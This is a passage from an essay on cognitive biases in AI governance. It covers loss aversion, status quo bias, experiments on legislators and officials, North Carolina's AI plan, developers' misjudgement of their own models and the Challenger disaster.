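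Now suppose another country has already paused and is thinking of starting again. It would gain 50 points of lead, which it values at 31, and lose 60 points of safety, which it values at −83, so it stays paused. Both governments have the same values and face the same trade-off, but loss aversion makes one hasty and the other cautious. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their formula from choices about money, so the exact figures are only an illustration.

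A regulator deciding whether to approve a new AI product is usually in the second country's position. If an approved medical system harms ten patients, everyone sees a loss. If the regulator delays a system that would have saved twenty, those patients die of a disease they already had, and their deaths look like part of the status quo. An executive at a developer may see an announced launch date as something the company already has, so any delay for testing feels like a loss. Loss aversion could then make the regulator too slow and the executive too quick, even when both have the same evidence.

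Giving a loss extra weight can also be sensible. A family with $10,000 in savings should probably refuse to bet it all on a coin flip, even if a win would bring $12,000, because losing would hurt them more than winning would help. A catastrophe that ends human control over AI would be worse still, since nobody could try again afterwards. The extra weight is a bias when it changes with how the loss is described rather than with its consequences.

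### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and all could swap. Since the experimenters handed out the gifts without regard to taste, about half the students should have preferred the other gift, but only about a tenth swapped.

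Loss aversion is the usual explanation, because giving up the mug feels like a loss. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that a tendency to leave things as they are explains such results equally well. Even people who turn down a favourable bet may be keeping to the status quo, since refusing a bet means doing nothing. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Describing the alternative's benefits more fully may help if officials keep a rule because they fear a loss, but an expiry date that forces them to decide again would help more if they just don't get round to changing it.

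The status quo in AI isn't always obvious. If a legislature does nothing, companies carry on training stronger systems, which leads to a very different world within a few years. Someone who opposes a new law because it would change too much may therefore be choosing a much larger change. But when a product needs an agency's approval, the agency's inaction keeps the product off the market.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check on status quo bias. When someone thinks that increasing a quantity would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask them whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they believe the present level is about the best possible and should be able to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a plausible explanation for their view.

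Suppose a developer tests each new model for four weeks before release, and its managers reject a proposal to test for eight. Someone can ask them whether two weeks would be better. If they reject that too, they need a reason why four weeks is about right. Evidence that testers find most serious faults in the first month and very few in the second would be a good reason. It would be a poor reason that the company has always tested for four weeks, especially if it chose that period for much weaker models.

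Bostrom and Ord recognised that there can be some reason to keep the present level. A long process of adjustment may have brought it close to the best level, a change may be expensive to make, and the results of a change may be uncertain. The argument from adjustment is often weak for AI, because many current practices are only a few years old and companies chose some of them in a hurry. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, particularly for irreversible changes such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

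For cases where these reasons seem to apply, they devised the double reversal test. Suppose an agency's head opposes more thorough testing of AI models. Half the agency's testers then leave, and it buys automated tools that make up for the loss. A year later the testers return. If the head would keep the tools, even though the agency would then test more thoroughly than it did at first, that suggests the original objection was mainly an attachment to the old level of testing. If the head would scrap the tools because they now produce more reports than anyone can read, the objection had a real basis.

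Neither test shows which way policy should move, because someone who opposes a pause can fail either one, and so can someone who opposes ending a pause.

### How well the findings have held up

In 2020, researchers repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the questions, although most effects were smaller. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between questions also matched prospect theory's predictions. The exception concerned people's tendency to avoid risks when they could gain and take them when they could lose, which appeared in 73% of the tests for it across countries. The other five effects appeared everywhere.

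This weakness matters for the policy example because the switch from caution to racing depends on that tendency. Many people would probably still make the switch, but a government can't assume that all its advisers would. The researchers also said that their results don't answer every criticism of loss aversion.

The largest body of evidence on the size of loss aversion comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. On average, people gave losses 1.955 times the weight of gains, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Some studies with very high estimates pull this average up. In a working version of the paper, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) gave a median of 1.69 and mentioned two earlier reviews of narrower sets of studies, which reached 1.31 and 1.49.

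In the imaginary pause, a leading country that gives up 50 points of lead would demand 126 points of safety in return if the factor is 2.25, 107 if it is 1.955, and 68 if it is 1.31. An analyst who uses 2.25 because it is famous is relying on a 1992 study of 25 students.

People also differ widely around the average. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024), 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans accepted an unfavourable coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12, compared with 28% of a group of students. Across three surveys, about half of Americans were loss tolerant, giving losses less weight than gains. A fondness for gambling alone doesn't explain these results, since only 39% of the 1,000 Americans preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90.

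Economists predicted the students' behaviour almost exactly. But they expected only 30% of the general public to accept the coin flip, half the true figure, and only 10% of the economists said they would accept it themselves. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. Chapman and colleagues did not test officials, but if the same pattern holds for them, officials may be more loss averse than their voters and not realise it.

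In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, a review of the evidence, the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker (2017) rejected loss aversion as a general principle, concluding that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. They argued that researchers should study when losses matter more and when gains do. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied that the critique was worthwhile but its conclusion overstated. They accepted that loss aversion is less firmly established and less universal than most people think, but pointed out that many people turn down bets strongly in their favour, which is hard to explain if losses and gains count equally.

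*Moderating Loss Aversion* answers the critics with data from 17,720 people in five samples. People with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss averse, but even the most knowledgeable were loss averse on average. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about it, but not about comfort. By analogy, an AI engineer might weigh losses and gains in model performance quite evenly but still overreact to a loss of national prestige.

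However, the way researchers present the bets affects this result. Suppose a list offers a chance to win $6 against possible losses of $2, $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7. Only the last bet is unfavourable, so anyone who rejects the worst two or three will look loss averse. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced the original result with the original method. When they presented gains and losses evenly and in random order to 2,001 people, they found loss aversion only for large losses, not for small amounts.

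The evidence for loss aversion is therefore stronger when the stakes are high, as they are in AI policy. But the high stakes in these experiments were sums of money that a participant could lose, not thousands of lives or a country's security. Officials also decide mostly about other people's losses. Experiments with politicians have found framing effects, but how much a minister overweights a national loss is unknown. The evidence supports checking whether a choice depends on its reference point, but not correcting an official's judgement by a fixed amount.

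### Checks for a decision-maker

Knowing about these effects does little to prevent them. In the 19-country study, participants who had heard of loss aversion chose almost the same options as those who hadn't. A ministry or developer will probably reduce these effects more by changing how it presents a decision than by warning people about bias.

An organization can start by describing the choice from two reference points. For a proposed six-month pause, one version would measure from today: "The pause gives us six months to finish testing, and we keep the systems we have." The other would measure from the expected future: "The pause costs us six months of the progress we planned." Some staff should read the first version and others the second, and everyone should make a recommendation before comparing notes. If those who read the second version are much more eager to continue development,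 the wording is affecting the advice.

A third version should then describe where each option leads, without mentioning gains or losses. It could cover which systems the country and its rivals would probably have in two years, what testers would have checked by then, and how likely various harms would be. This version has to replace "losing the race" with a quantity, such as being four months behind on a particular military use. Some feared losses will turn out to be small, and others will look worse than the slogan made them sound.

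Staff who use an AI system to draft such advice should give it both versions too. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that three AI models gave opposite answers to a version of the disease problem depending on whether it mentioned people saved or deaths. One gave consistent answers after an update. These models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the test takes a minute to repeat.

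An agency that makes many similar decisions should evaluate them together. Suppose it considers ten AI products, each with an even chance of bringing 150 in benefits or 100 in harm. The median student in the 1992 experiment would reject each one, because the possible gain is less than twice the possible loss. Yet if the agency approves all ten and the outcomes are independent, it can expect a net benefit of 250, with only a 17% chance of a net loss.

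That calculation fails if the products all run on the same AI model, because one hidden fault could make all ten harmful at once. It also fails if a single loss would be too great to recover from. The agency should therefore ask whether people could repair each possible loss, and how long that would take. It should count repairable losses at their actual size. If a loss couldn't be repaired, the agency has a reason to give it extra weight, and should write that reason down so that others can check whether it would still hold if the same outcome were described as a missed gain.

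## How legislators and officials decide in practice

Most experiments on gains, losses and the status quo tested students or members of the public, but the people who make AI laws make public decisions for a living. Legislators have expert advisers, and voters can remove them for bad decisions. Civil servants often have degrees in economics or science. Experience and responsibility might protect these people from the usual errors. Several research teams have tested this by giving politicians and officials the same problems.

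### Members of parliament and citizens

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel with citizens of the same countries. The politicians answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews, so an assistant could hardly have answered for them. In 2014, 154 of them took a version of the disease problem, and in 2015 up to 382 took three other tests. About 1,500 to 4,400 citizens took each test online. The figures below come from the paper's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

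| Test | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the options described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when the options described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a programme that had fallen short | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the economic plan presented as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years, instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

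Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the politicians' willingness to gamble by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35, so holding office did not protect politicians from framing effects. The evidence for individual countries is weaker. Only 29 Israeli politicians took the test, and their shift from 53% to 69% could be due to chance.

The status quo test offered two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit, the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers presented each plan as current policy to about half of the participants. Among politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo, but only 34% did when it was the alternative. According to the paper's abstract, politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do, but the gap of three percentage points between the two groups is too small to show that, and it is safer to say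 that they stick to it about equally.

The last row concerns time discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the longer the wait for it. Participants chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. Politicians wanted about 43% more money to wait the extra year and a half, almost the same as citizens. Mentioning an election raised the sum politicians wanted from $14 million to $14.65 million, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers excluded about 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens for inconsistent answers, such as being willing to wait for $14 million but not for $17 million.

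### Elections and risk-taking

Accountability to voters can make politicians either more or less willing to take risks, so it is not a reliable safeguard against gambles. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians from across the United States. The wording of the problem changed their choices. Reminding them of their accountability to voters made them more willing to take risks, but only if they wanted to stand for re-election. A similar reminder had no clear effect on the members of parliament tested, though in Belgium it seemed to make them more cautious.

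*Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) studied members of the same three national parliaments. Those who felt surer of re-election were more willing to take risks. Overestimating their chances explained most of this link, while actually having a safe seat was not associated with risk-taking. These findings are correlational, and a generally optimistic temperament could produce both the overconfidence and the willingness to take risks.

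### Officials who work with data

Elected politicians rely on civil servants to read the evidence for them. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of the UK's Department for International Development (DFID), whose job includes turning research into policy advice. In the study's version of the disease problem, 22% chose the risky treatment when the options mentioned people saved and 65% when they mentioned deaths. The two versions were not perfectly equivalent, because the "saved" version didn't say that everyone else would die. Still, the gap is close to the one Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981.

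In another experiment, staff said which conclusion a small table of results supported. Some saw a table about a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers in a table about the minimum wage. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that a quick glance gives the wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose the poorest people's incomes rose in 200 of 300 places that increased the minimum wage, and in 100 of 125 places that didn't. The increase looks helpful because 200 is more than 100. But incomes rose in 67% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the data support the opposite conclusion.

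On the skin cream question, 65% of the staff answered correctly, but on the minimum wage question only 45% did, which is worse than chance. Part of the reason seems to be motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, people who strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people with neutral views. When the data showed that it helped the poor, people at the other end of the scale were 7.2 points less likely to do so. Political views made no difference to answers about the skin cream.

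These ideological effects are much smaller than the overall drop of 20 points, so something else probably contributed. The minimum wage problem had a more complicated story and described an observational study instead of an experiment. But the drop remained when Banuri and colleagues adjusted for how good people thought the study was. Staff with economics degrees read the table better in both versions, but their training didn't remove the gap between the two topics.

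### Continuing a failing programme

Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course because of what one has already spent on it. Critics often see it behind obsolete building projects and long wars. Sheffer and colleagues tested it with a scenario in which a government programme had lent $500 million to small businesses. Some participants read that the programme had recovered $450 million, and others that it had recovered only $300 million. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million, and forecast that it would recover this money and the entire shortfall within a year.

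The politicians were clearly more willing than the citizens to extend the programme, and the researchers treat this as a stronger tendency to escalate. But voting for the extension was not obviously a mistake, because a legislator could ignore the past spending entirely and still have reason to vote yes. In the version with the larger shortfall, the government would spend $100 million and get $300 million back if the forecast was right. The programme had so far returned 60% of what the department promised, and at that rate the government would still get back $180 million, or $135 million in the version with the smaller shortfall.

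Politicians were slightly less willing to continue after the larger loss (81% against 86%), though the difference could be chance. If past losses had driven the votes, the larger loss should have increased support for continuing. But a larger loss also makes a programme look worse, which may have hidden some escalation. The politicians may simply have trusted the department's forecast more than the citizens did.

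The World Bank's 2018 brief *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases* describes a $500 million project that had become unlikely to achieve anything after a policy change. Development staff put the likelihood that they would pay out the rest of the money at 40% on average when 30% had been spent, and at 49% when 70% had been spent. Part of this increase may be reasonable, because finishing the project would cost $150 million in the second case instead of $350 million. The staff also thought their colleagues were more likely to continue than they were themselves. If everyone in an office believes this, a project could survive even though most of them privately want to stop it.

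Outside the laboratory, escalation is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics. Sheffer and Loewen, writing in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), suggest that it contributed to the Republicans' unpopular attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. President Trump had asked senators how they could fail to act "after promising it for years". They acknowledge that many Republicans believed in repeal or feared their donors. A politician who breaks a promise may also lose votes at the next election, and a rational person would take that future loss into account.

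### How different are elites?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer brought together 26 studies in which elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, took part in the same experiment as ordinary people. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that he made 162 comparisons. Elites and the public reacted significantly differently in 39 of them, but in only 19, about 12%, after he corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce.

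Guntermann and Lenz removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, which raised the share in which elites and the public differed to 23%. They also found that most of the treatments had hardly affected anyone, with only 28 having a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike even if their judgement differs. Where the treatment did affect the public, the two groups differed in 43% of cases. That figure rests on few experiments, and selecting those that affected the public favours ones where the public happened to react strongly. Kertzer's average is therefore weak evidence that elites and the public think alike. The framing experiments are better evidence because they strongly affected both groups.

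Elites often hold different opinions from the public, and their expertise may not be the reason. Kertzer compared opinions on foreign policy and found that elites and the public agreed much more closely once he allowed for differences such as age and education. In 1986, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) concludes that elites argue from their class and background instead of their expertise. That goes further than Kertzer, who said this of many gaps in opinion but not all. Even so, a committee on AI that hears ten officials with similar backgrounds should not treat their agreement as ten independent expert opinions.

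### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to AI policy relies on analogy. Framing effects are the most likely to carry over, because they appeared among national politicians, local politicians and trained civil servants. An official who reads that the country would lose its lead under a testing rule may well judge the rule differently from one who reads that the country would gain safer systems. The status quo result probably carries over too. The evidence on escalation is too weak to predict confidently that legislators will keep funding, say, an AI system for benefits claims after it has failed.

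Motivated reasoning may be a growing danger as people come to hold strong political views about AI. Officials who already favour strict or loose rules may misread a table comparing the number of AI incidents under each, even if they would correctly read the same numbers about a skin cream. A ministry could guard against this by having some analysts interpret the table with neutral labels, such as "policy A" and "policy B", before they learn what the policies are.

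Participants in these experiments also decided quickly, and their answers had no real consequences. An AI bill passes through committees, party leaders, lawyers and lobbyists, who may correct one legislator's mistake or may all share it. Dercon (2016) warned in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, a presentation of the staff experiments, that the results did not mean the organisations themselves were biased. To see how an institution decides, researchers also have to look at its powers, staff and procedures.

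### North Carolina's AI plan

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, followed North Carolina as it wrote a statewide plan for AI. They interviewed nine members of the state's advisory AI Leadership Council, five before the plan came out in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 31 documents about North Carolina and 18 reports, each from a single other state.

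North Carolina started by gathering information about the state's own AI systems. An August 2025 policy requires agencies to inventory and monitor these systems. In September 2025 the governor ordered each Cabinet agency to set up an oversight team. The August policy also directs agencies to notify people their AI may affect, but it explicitly gives no one an enforceable right to that notice.

The July plan makes 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date, but none is binding. To let residents challenge decisions, it proposes a way for the public to give feedback by December 2026, disclosure of AI use to benefits claimants by March 2027, and a contact person for complaints in each Cabinet agency by December 2027. As of 8 September 2026, Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that gave residents an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a decision the state had made with AI.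 Claimants can still appeal under general law, but those who don't know that AI was involved have little reason to question its part in the decision.

Members of the council gave several reasons for a plan that was broad, short-term and advisory. One said AI was "coming either way". Another thought "the first states to organize" would win, and said the state needed people's trust before it could move forward. A third did not want a ten-year plan for something so uncertain. Gaikwad and colleagues illustrate each reason with a remark from one person, so a reader can't tell how many of the nine agreed.

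### Bias, satisficing or politics?

North Carolina can't stop companies elsewhere from developing AI, so the belief that AI is coming anyway is reasonable if it refers to AI in general. But the state decides whether its own benefits offices use AI, so the belief would be wrong if it referred to them. It is unclear from the remark which the member meant.

The interviews don't provide enough support for the claim that early states will win. Supporting it would require specifying what they win, whether investment or better services, and showing that states that organised early in the past got more of it. Members also described asking which other states had already tried something, and a state that copies a tested idea benefits from going second. The claim may be wrong, but a wrong or unsupported belief isn't enough to show a cognitive bias, which requires a systematic error.

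Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, fits the evidence better. An agency can assign an inventory to an existing office, but a complaints process with real authority needs new staff and legal powers. One member said that the council had paced some commitments to avoid overloading the people who had to carry them out. Other governments face the same limits. Vermont's AI task force reported in 2020 that it had too little time to work out which AI applications agencies should use. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 AI requirements for federal agencies.

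Whether this satisficing was sensible depends on the minimum standard. An inventory is enough for a governor who wants to know which systems the state runs, but it doesn't help a claimant whom an AI system has wrongly marked as ineligible. It would be a poor final step, but it may be the best available first step, because a state can hardly handle complaints about systems it doesn't know it has.

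Politics and the division of powers also explain much of the pattern. The governor could order inventories without the state legislature, but only the legislature can give residents a right to sue. Two bills with enforcement provisions have been stuck in committee since 2025. One council member warned of the large AI companies' "enormous influence". Another heard more from a vendor than from constituents, but also described the industry as "begging for guardrails". The legislature did act in 2024, when it made AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children a crime. That harm has an obvious culprit and victim, whereas a claimant harmed by an agency's software may not know it.

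Limited staff and divided powers can explain North Carolina's choices without any error of judgement, so the study is better evidence of satisficing than of bias. Members had some reason to prefer this explanation, since a shortage of staff is easier to admit than pressure from companies. Colorado's legislature chose differently in May 2026, when it replaced its AI law with one that gives consumers notice, correction and human review, enforced by the attorney general.

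The plan's dates will help test these explanations. If the state was only doing things in order, the feedback scheme should name an office with the power to act, and bills that match the recommendations should advance in 2027. If it was putting off the difficult part, officials will probably repeat the same recommendations when the deadlines arrive. Gaikwad and colleagues also worry, but have not shown, that legislators will treat inventories and a published plan as proof that the state has AI under control. If that happens, satisficing will have led to a real error, because an inventory doesn't protect anyone from the systems it lists.

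### How policymakers see catastrophic risk

North Carolina's council dealt mainly with everyday uses of AI. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) asked about dangers to humanity as a whole. From late 2019 into 2020, they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. They found participants through trusted contacts and further introductions, so the group may not be typical. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released.

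Many participants doubted that existing arrangements would cope. One who had written AI policy was not sure how governments would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. Several expected serious action only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a senior adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would likewise prepare for pandemics too late.

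They attributed this mostly to incentives and workload. Agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not happen, and international officials have to respond to the daily news and to rivals for their budgets. One participant compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. If that is right, legislators may neglect a catastrophic risk without having judged it to be small.

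The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a subject has simply dropped off the agenda, a small effort can put it back. One participant persuaded a congressional staff member to change a few words in a directive, which moved a significant amount of money to research on ethics, even though the staff member's boss neither understood nor cared about the issue. Another participant thought that "tail end risk mitigation" would worry senior leaders less than "global catastrophic risk". Better wording will help much less when countries hold back because they fear losing a military or economic advantage.

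Nathan and Hyams report no new obstacles in individual judgement. This doesn't conflict with the experiments on politicians, because interviews are likely to miss biases that people can't easily notice in themselves, such as when a question's wording has changed their answer. Interviewees can describe the pressures of the job, such as their workload, which experiments on individuals don't capture.

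### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers often have to decide before they know whether a danger is real. Gaikwad and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term they take from the International AI Safety Report of 2026. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

Suppose a government estimates a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. A dangerous system will eventually cause harm worth 100 unless a rule prevents it. The rule costs 1 a year for ten years, and a one-year study will determine whether the danger is real. The table shows the average cost of each policy. All figures are invented.

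| Policy | If no harm can occur during the study | If a real danger has a 50% chance of striking during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 10 | 10 |
| Rule now, repealed after a year if there is no danger | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| No rule until the study is finished | 1.8 | 11.8 |

The temporary rule costs 1 in the first year and has a 20% chance of costing 1 a year for nine more years, for an expected cost of 2.8. Waiting saves the first year's cost but exposes people to the danger while the study runs. In this example, waiting costs less than a temporary rule only if a real danger has less than a 5% chance of striking during the study. It costs less than a permanent rule if that chance is below 41%. Much of the case for acting early therefore depends on whether the government would repeal an unnecessary rule.

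The experiments on politicians give some reason to doubt that a temporary rule would end. If legislators favour whatever is current policy, they may keep the rule for good, and its true cost will be closer to 10 than to 2.8. An expiry date could help, because the rule would then end unless legislators voted to renew it. But legislators with too much to do might let a useful rule lapse. The law could require a short public report on the evidence a few months before the expiry date, so that they at least have to consider whether to renew the rule.

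A study won't always settle the matter either. In a year, researchers can count the wrong decisions a benefits system makes, but they may learn much less about whether future AI systems would escape human control. A government that waits for conclusive evidence on that question could act too late to prevent the harm.

### Small steps and sudden harm

Many governments deal with uncertainty by making rules in small steps. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this approach "muddling through" in 1959. Policymakers make a limited change to what they already do, watch the consequences, and adjust. They don't need a complete theory of the problem or an accurate long-range forecast. New Jersey's approach to AI relies on small pilots, and one member of North Carolina's council called its guidance "a living document".

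Small steps suit many ordinary uses of AI because they limit the damage when officials misjudge something. If an agency tries a system in one office and it makes too many mistakes, the agency can fix or withdraw it before thousands of people suffer. Small steps also suit institutions with few staff.

But the method works only if policymakers find out what each step has done. In North Carolina, a claimant who suspects that AI made a mistake has no dedicated place to report it, so the state may never learn of the mistake. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that who is able to complain determines whose experience shapes the next revision. A right to challenge a decision protects the claimant and also gives policymakers information that an inventory can't provide.

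Small policy steps don't always add up to progress, because governments can reverse or delay them. The US government required its agencies to list their uses of AI in 2020, and in 2024 it added duties to notify people and let them opt out. In 2025 it removed both duties but kept the inventories. Governments can adopt and cancel executive rules like these quickly. Laws take longer to pass and usually last longer, although the European Union has postponed some of its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

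Sudden harm is the most serious problem for this approach. Suppose a legislature revises its AI rules every two years, while the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every six months. Just before the next revision, rules written for agents that handle two-hour tasks will apply to agents that handle 32-hour tasks. If the harm grows gradually, officials may notice it and revise the rules early. But if nothing goes wrong until an agent becomes able to disable a power grid, officials will have learned very little about that danger from the earlier steps, and a disaster may leave them no chance to adjust.

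Legislators can use small steps for harms that are visible and repairable, and prepare larger steps in advance for other harms. For instance, a law could let a regulator suspend a system for 30 days after a serious incident or a specified test result, with a court review during that time. Officials would then have the authority and a procedure before the crisis, when they have more time to think. They also need staff who can carry it out. North Carolina's plan includes a statewide contingency plan for AI, but it isn't due until September 2027, fourteen months after the state published its recommendations.

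## Developers' judgement of their own systems

A law can require a developer to test its models, but the developer's own staff usually make the first judgement of whether a model is safe enough, and sometimes the only one before release. They run tests, compare the results with limits that the company has mostly set itself, and give the remaining risk a rating such as "low" or "very low". They have spent months building the system, they use it every day, and a bad rating would delay its launch. If they underestimate a rare danger, years may pass before anything happens to correct them. Psychologists have studied all these conditions, but hardly ever among people who build AI.

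### Critch's list

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that could lead developers to misjudge a dangerous system. He intended it for a research agenda on AI and human survival, but removed it because a prospective co-author thought academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science. He published it only years later. Many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate, so Critch picked effects that had held up. He had in mind that a team might not realise that nobody could stop its system once it was running, or might realise this but wrongly believe that the system's aims were compatible with human survival.

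The illusion of control is an expectation of success higher than the odds warrant, typically because people feel they control something they don't. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket, and others took the one the seller gave them. When later asked their selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Critch cites a review of 53 such experiments. Unlike people buying lottery tickets, developers do control a great deal about a model, so the experiments are most relevant to the part of its behaviour that training doesn't reliably shape. Nobody can say exactly how large that part is.

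Optimism bias leads people to think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, divorce or crash a car. Critch expected developers to believe that their system was safer than other companies' systems, or that it might harm some people but would never kill the developers themselves. The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that many optimism studies can't distinguish a real bias from a pattern that can appear when people judge their risk accurately. If 5% of a group will get a disease and everyone knows their own fate, 95% will correctly say that their risk is below average. Similarly, four out of five developers could truthfully call their models safer than average if the fifth developer's model is dangerous enough to raise the average risk.

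The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. A 1989 review combined 208 experiments on it, most of which used simple things such as pictures and made-up words. People who like a technology also tend to rate its risks lower, as the experiments on nuclear power found, so a team that has worked with a model for six months might rate it safer than newcomers would on the same test results. The team would also have six months of evidence about the model, so to test this fairly, an experiment would have to give the newcomers the team's records.

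Critch's best evidence from a similar workplace concerns escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. In 2000, Mark Keil and colleagues surveyed information systems auditors and found that 30% to 40% of software projects had shown some escalation. The survey may overstate the bias, because the auditors were judging with hindsight and continuing a troubled project can be reasonable. Still, a developer that finds a model hard to control after months of training faces the same choice as those project managers. It can patch the model, which looks cheaper in the short term, or start again with a safer design.

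All these effects make developers more likely to judge their own systems safe. Critch acknowledged that overestimating the danger would deprive people of the benefits of AI, but he didn't think such overestimation was holding the field back. Some of the same biases could also lead people to overestimate danger, since a researcher who has spent ten years warning about one is also committed to a position.

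### Deadlines and welcome conclusions

Critch's list leaves out the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted they would finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 55. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days. People who predicted when someone else would finish tended to overestimate the time needed.

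The planning fallacy can shorten a developer's safety testing without anyone deciding to test less. Suppose a company schedules a launch in ten weeks, with six weeks for training and four for testing. If training takes eight weeks and the launch date doesn't change, the testers have two weeks to do four weeks' work.

Motivated reasoning may matter more. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Each privately guessed what a judge would award and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. When participants knew their side before reading the case file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Inflating a guess could only lose them the bonus, so they had no reason to bluff. Those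 who knew their side first had apparently read the same pages differently because they knew which conclusion would suit them. Safety staff who know the launch date before they see the test results are in a similar position.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. A pair of rubber rings should have sealed the joint, but the cold had stiffened them.

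NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known about the fault since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when hot gas eroded one of the rings. The design allowed for no erosion at all, but it happened again on later flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely. On a flight in January 1985, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so managers spoke of a "safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, thought they were misusing the term, because a safety factor is meant to let a part bear more than the expected load without any damage, and these rings were already damaged. Later in 1985, gas burned right through one ring and eroded its backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but repeatedly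 waived it.

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one shuttle. He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
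| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the engines' manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated that the space shuttle's main engines were at least a hundred times less likely to fail than the independent engineer did. However, the engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, so the record doesn't prove that the most pessimistic estimate was the best.

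On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait until the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters were at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. A senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. Challenger took off the next day at 36°F (2°C). The discussion had compared only the flights with damaged rings. Including the undamaged flights makes it obvious that damage was more common in the cold, since it occurred on all 4 flights below 66°F but only 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

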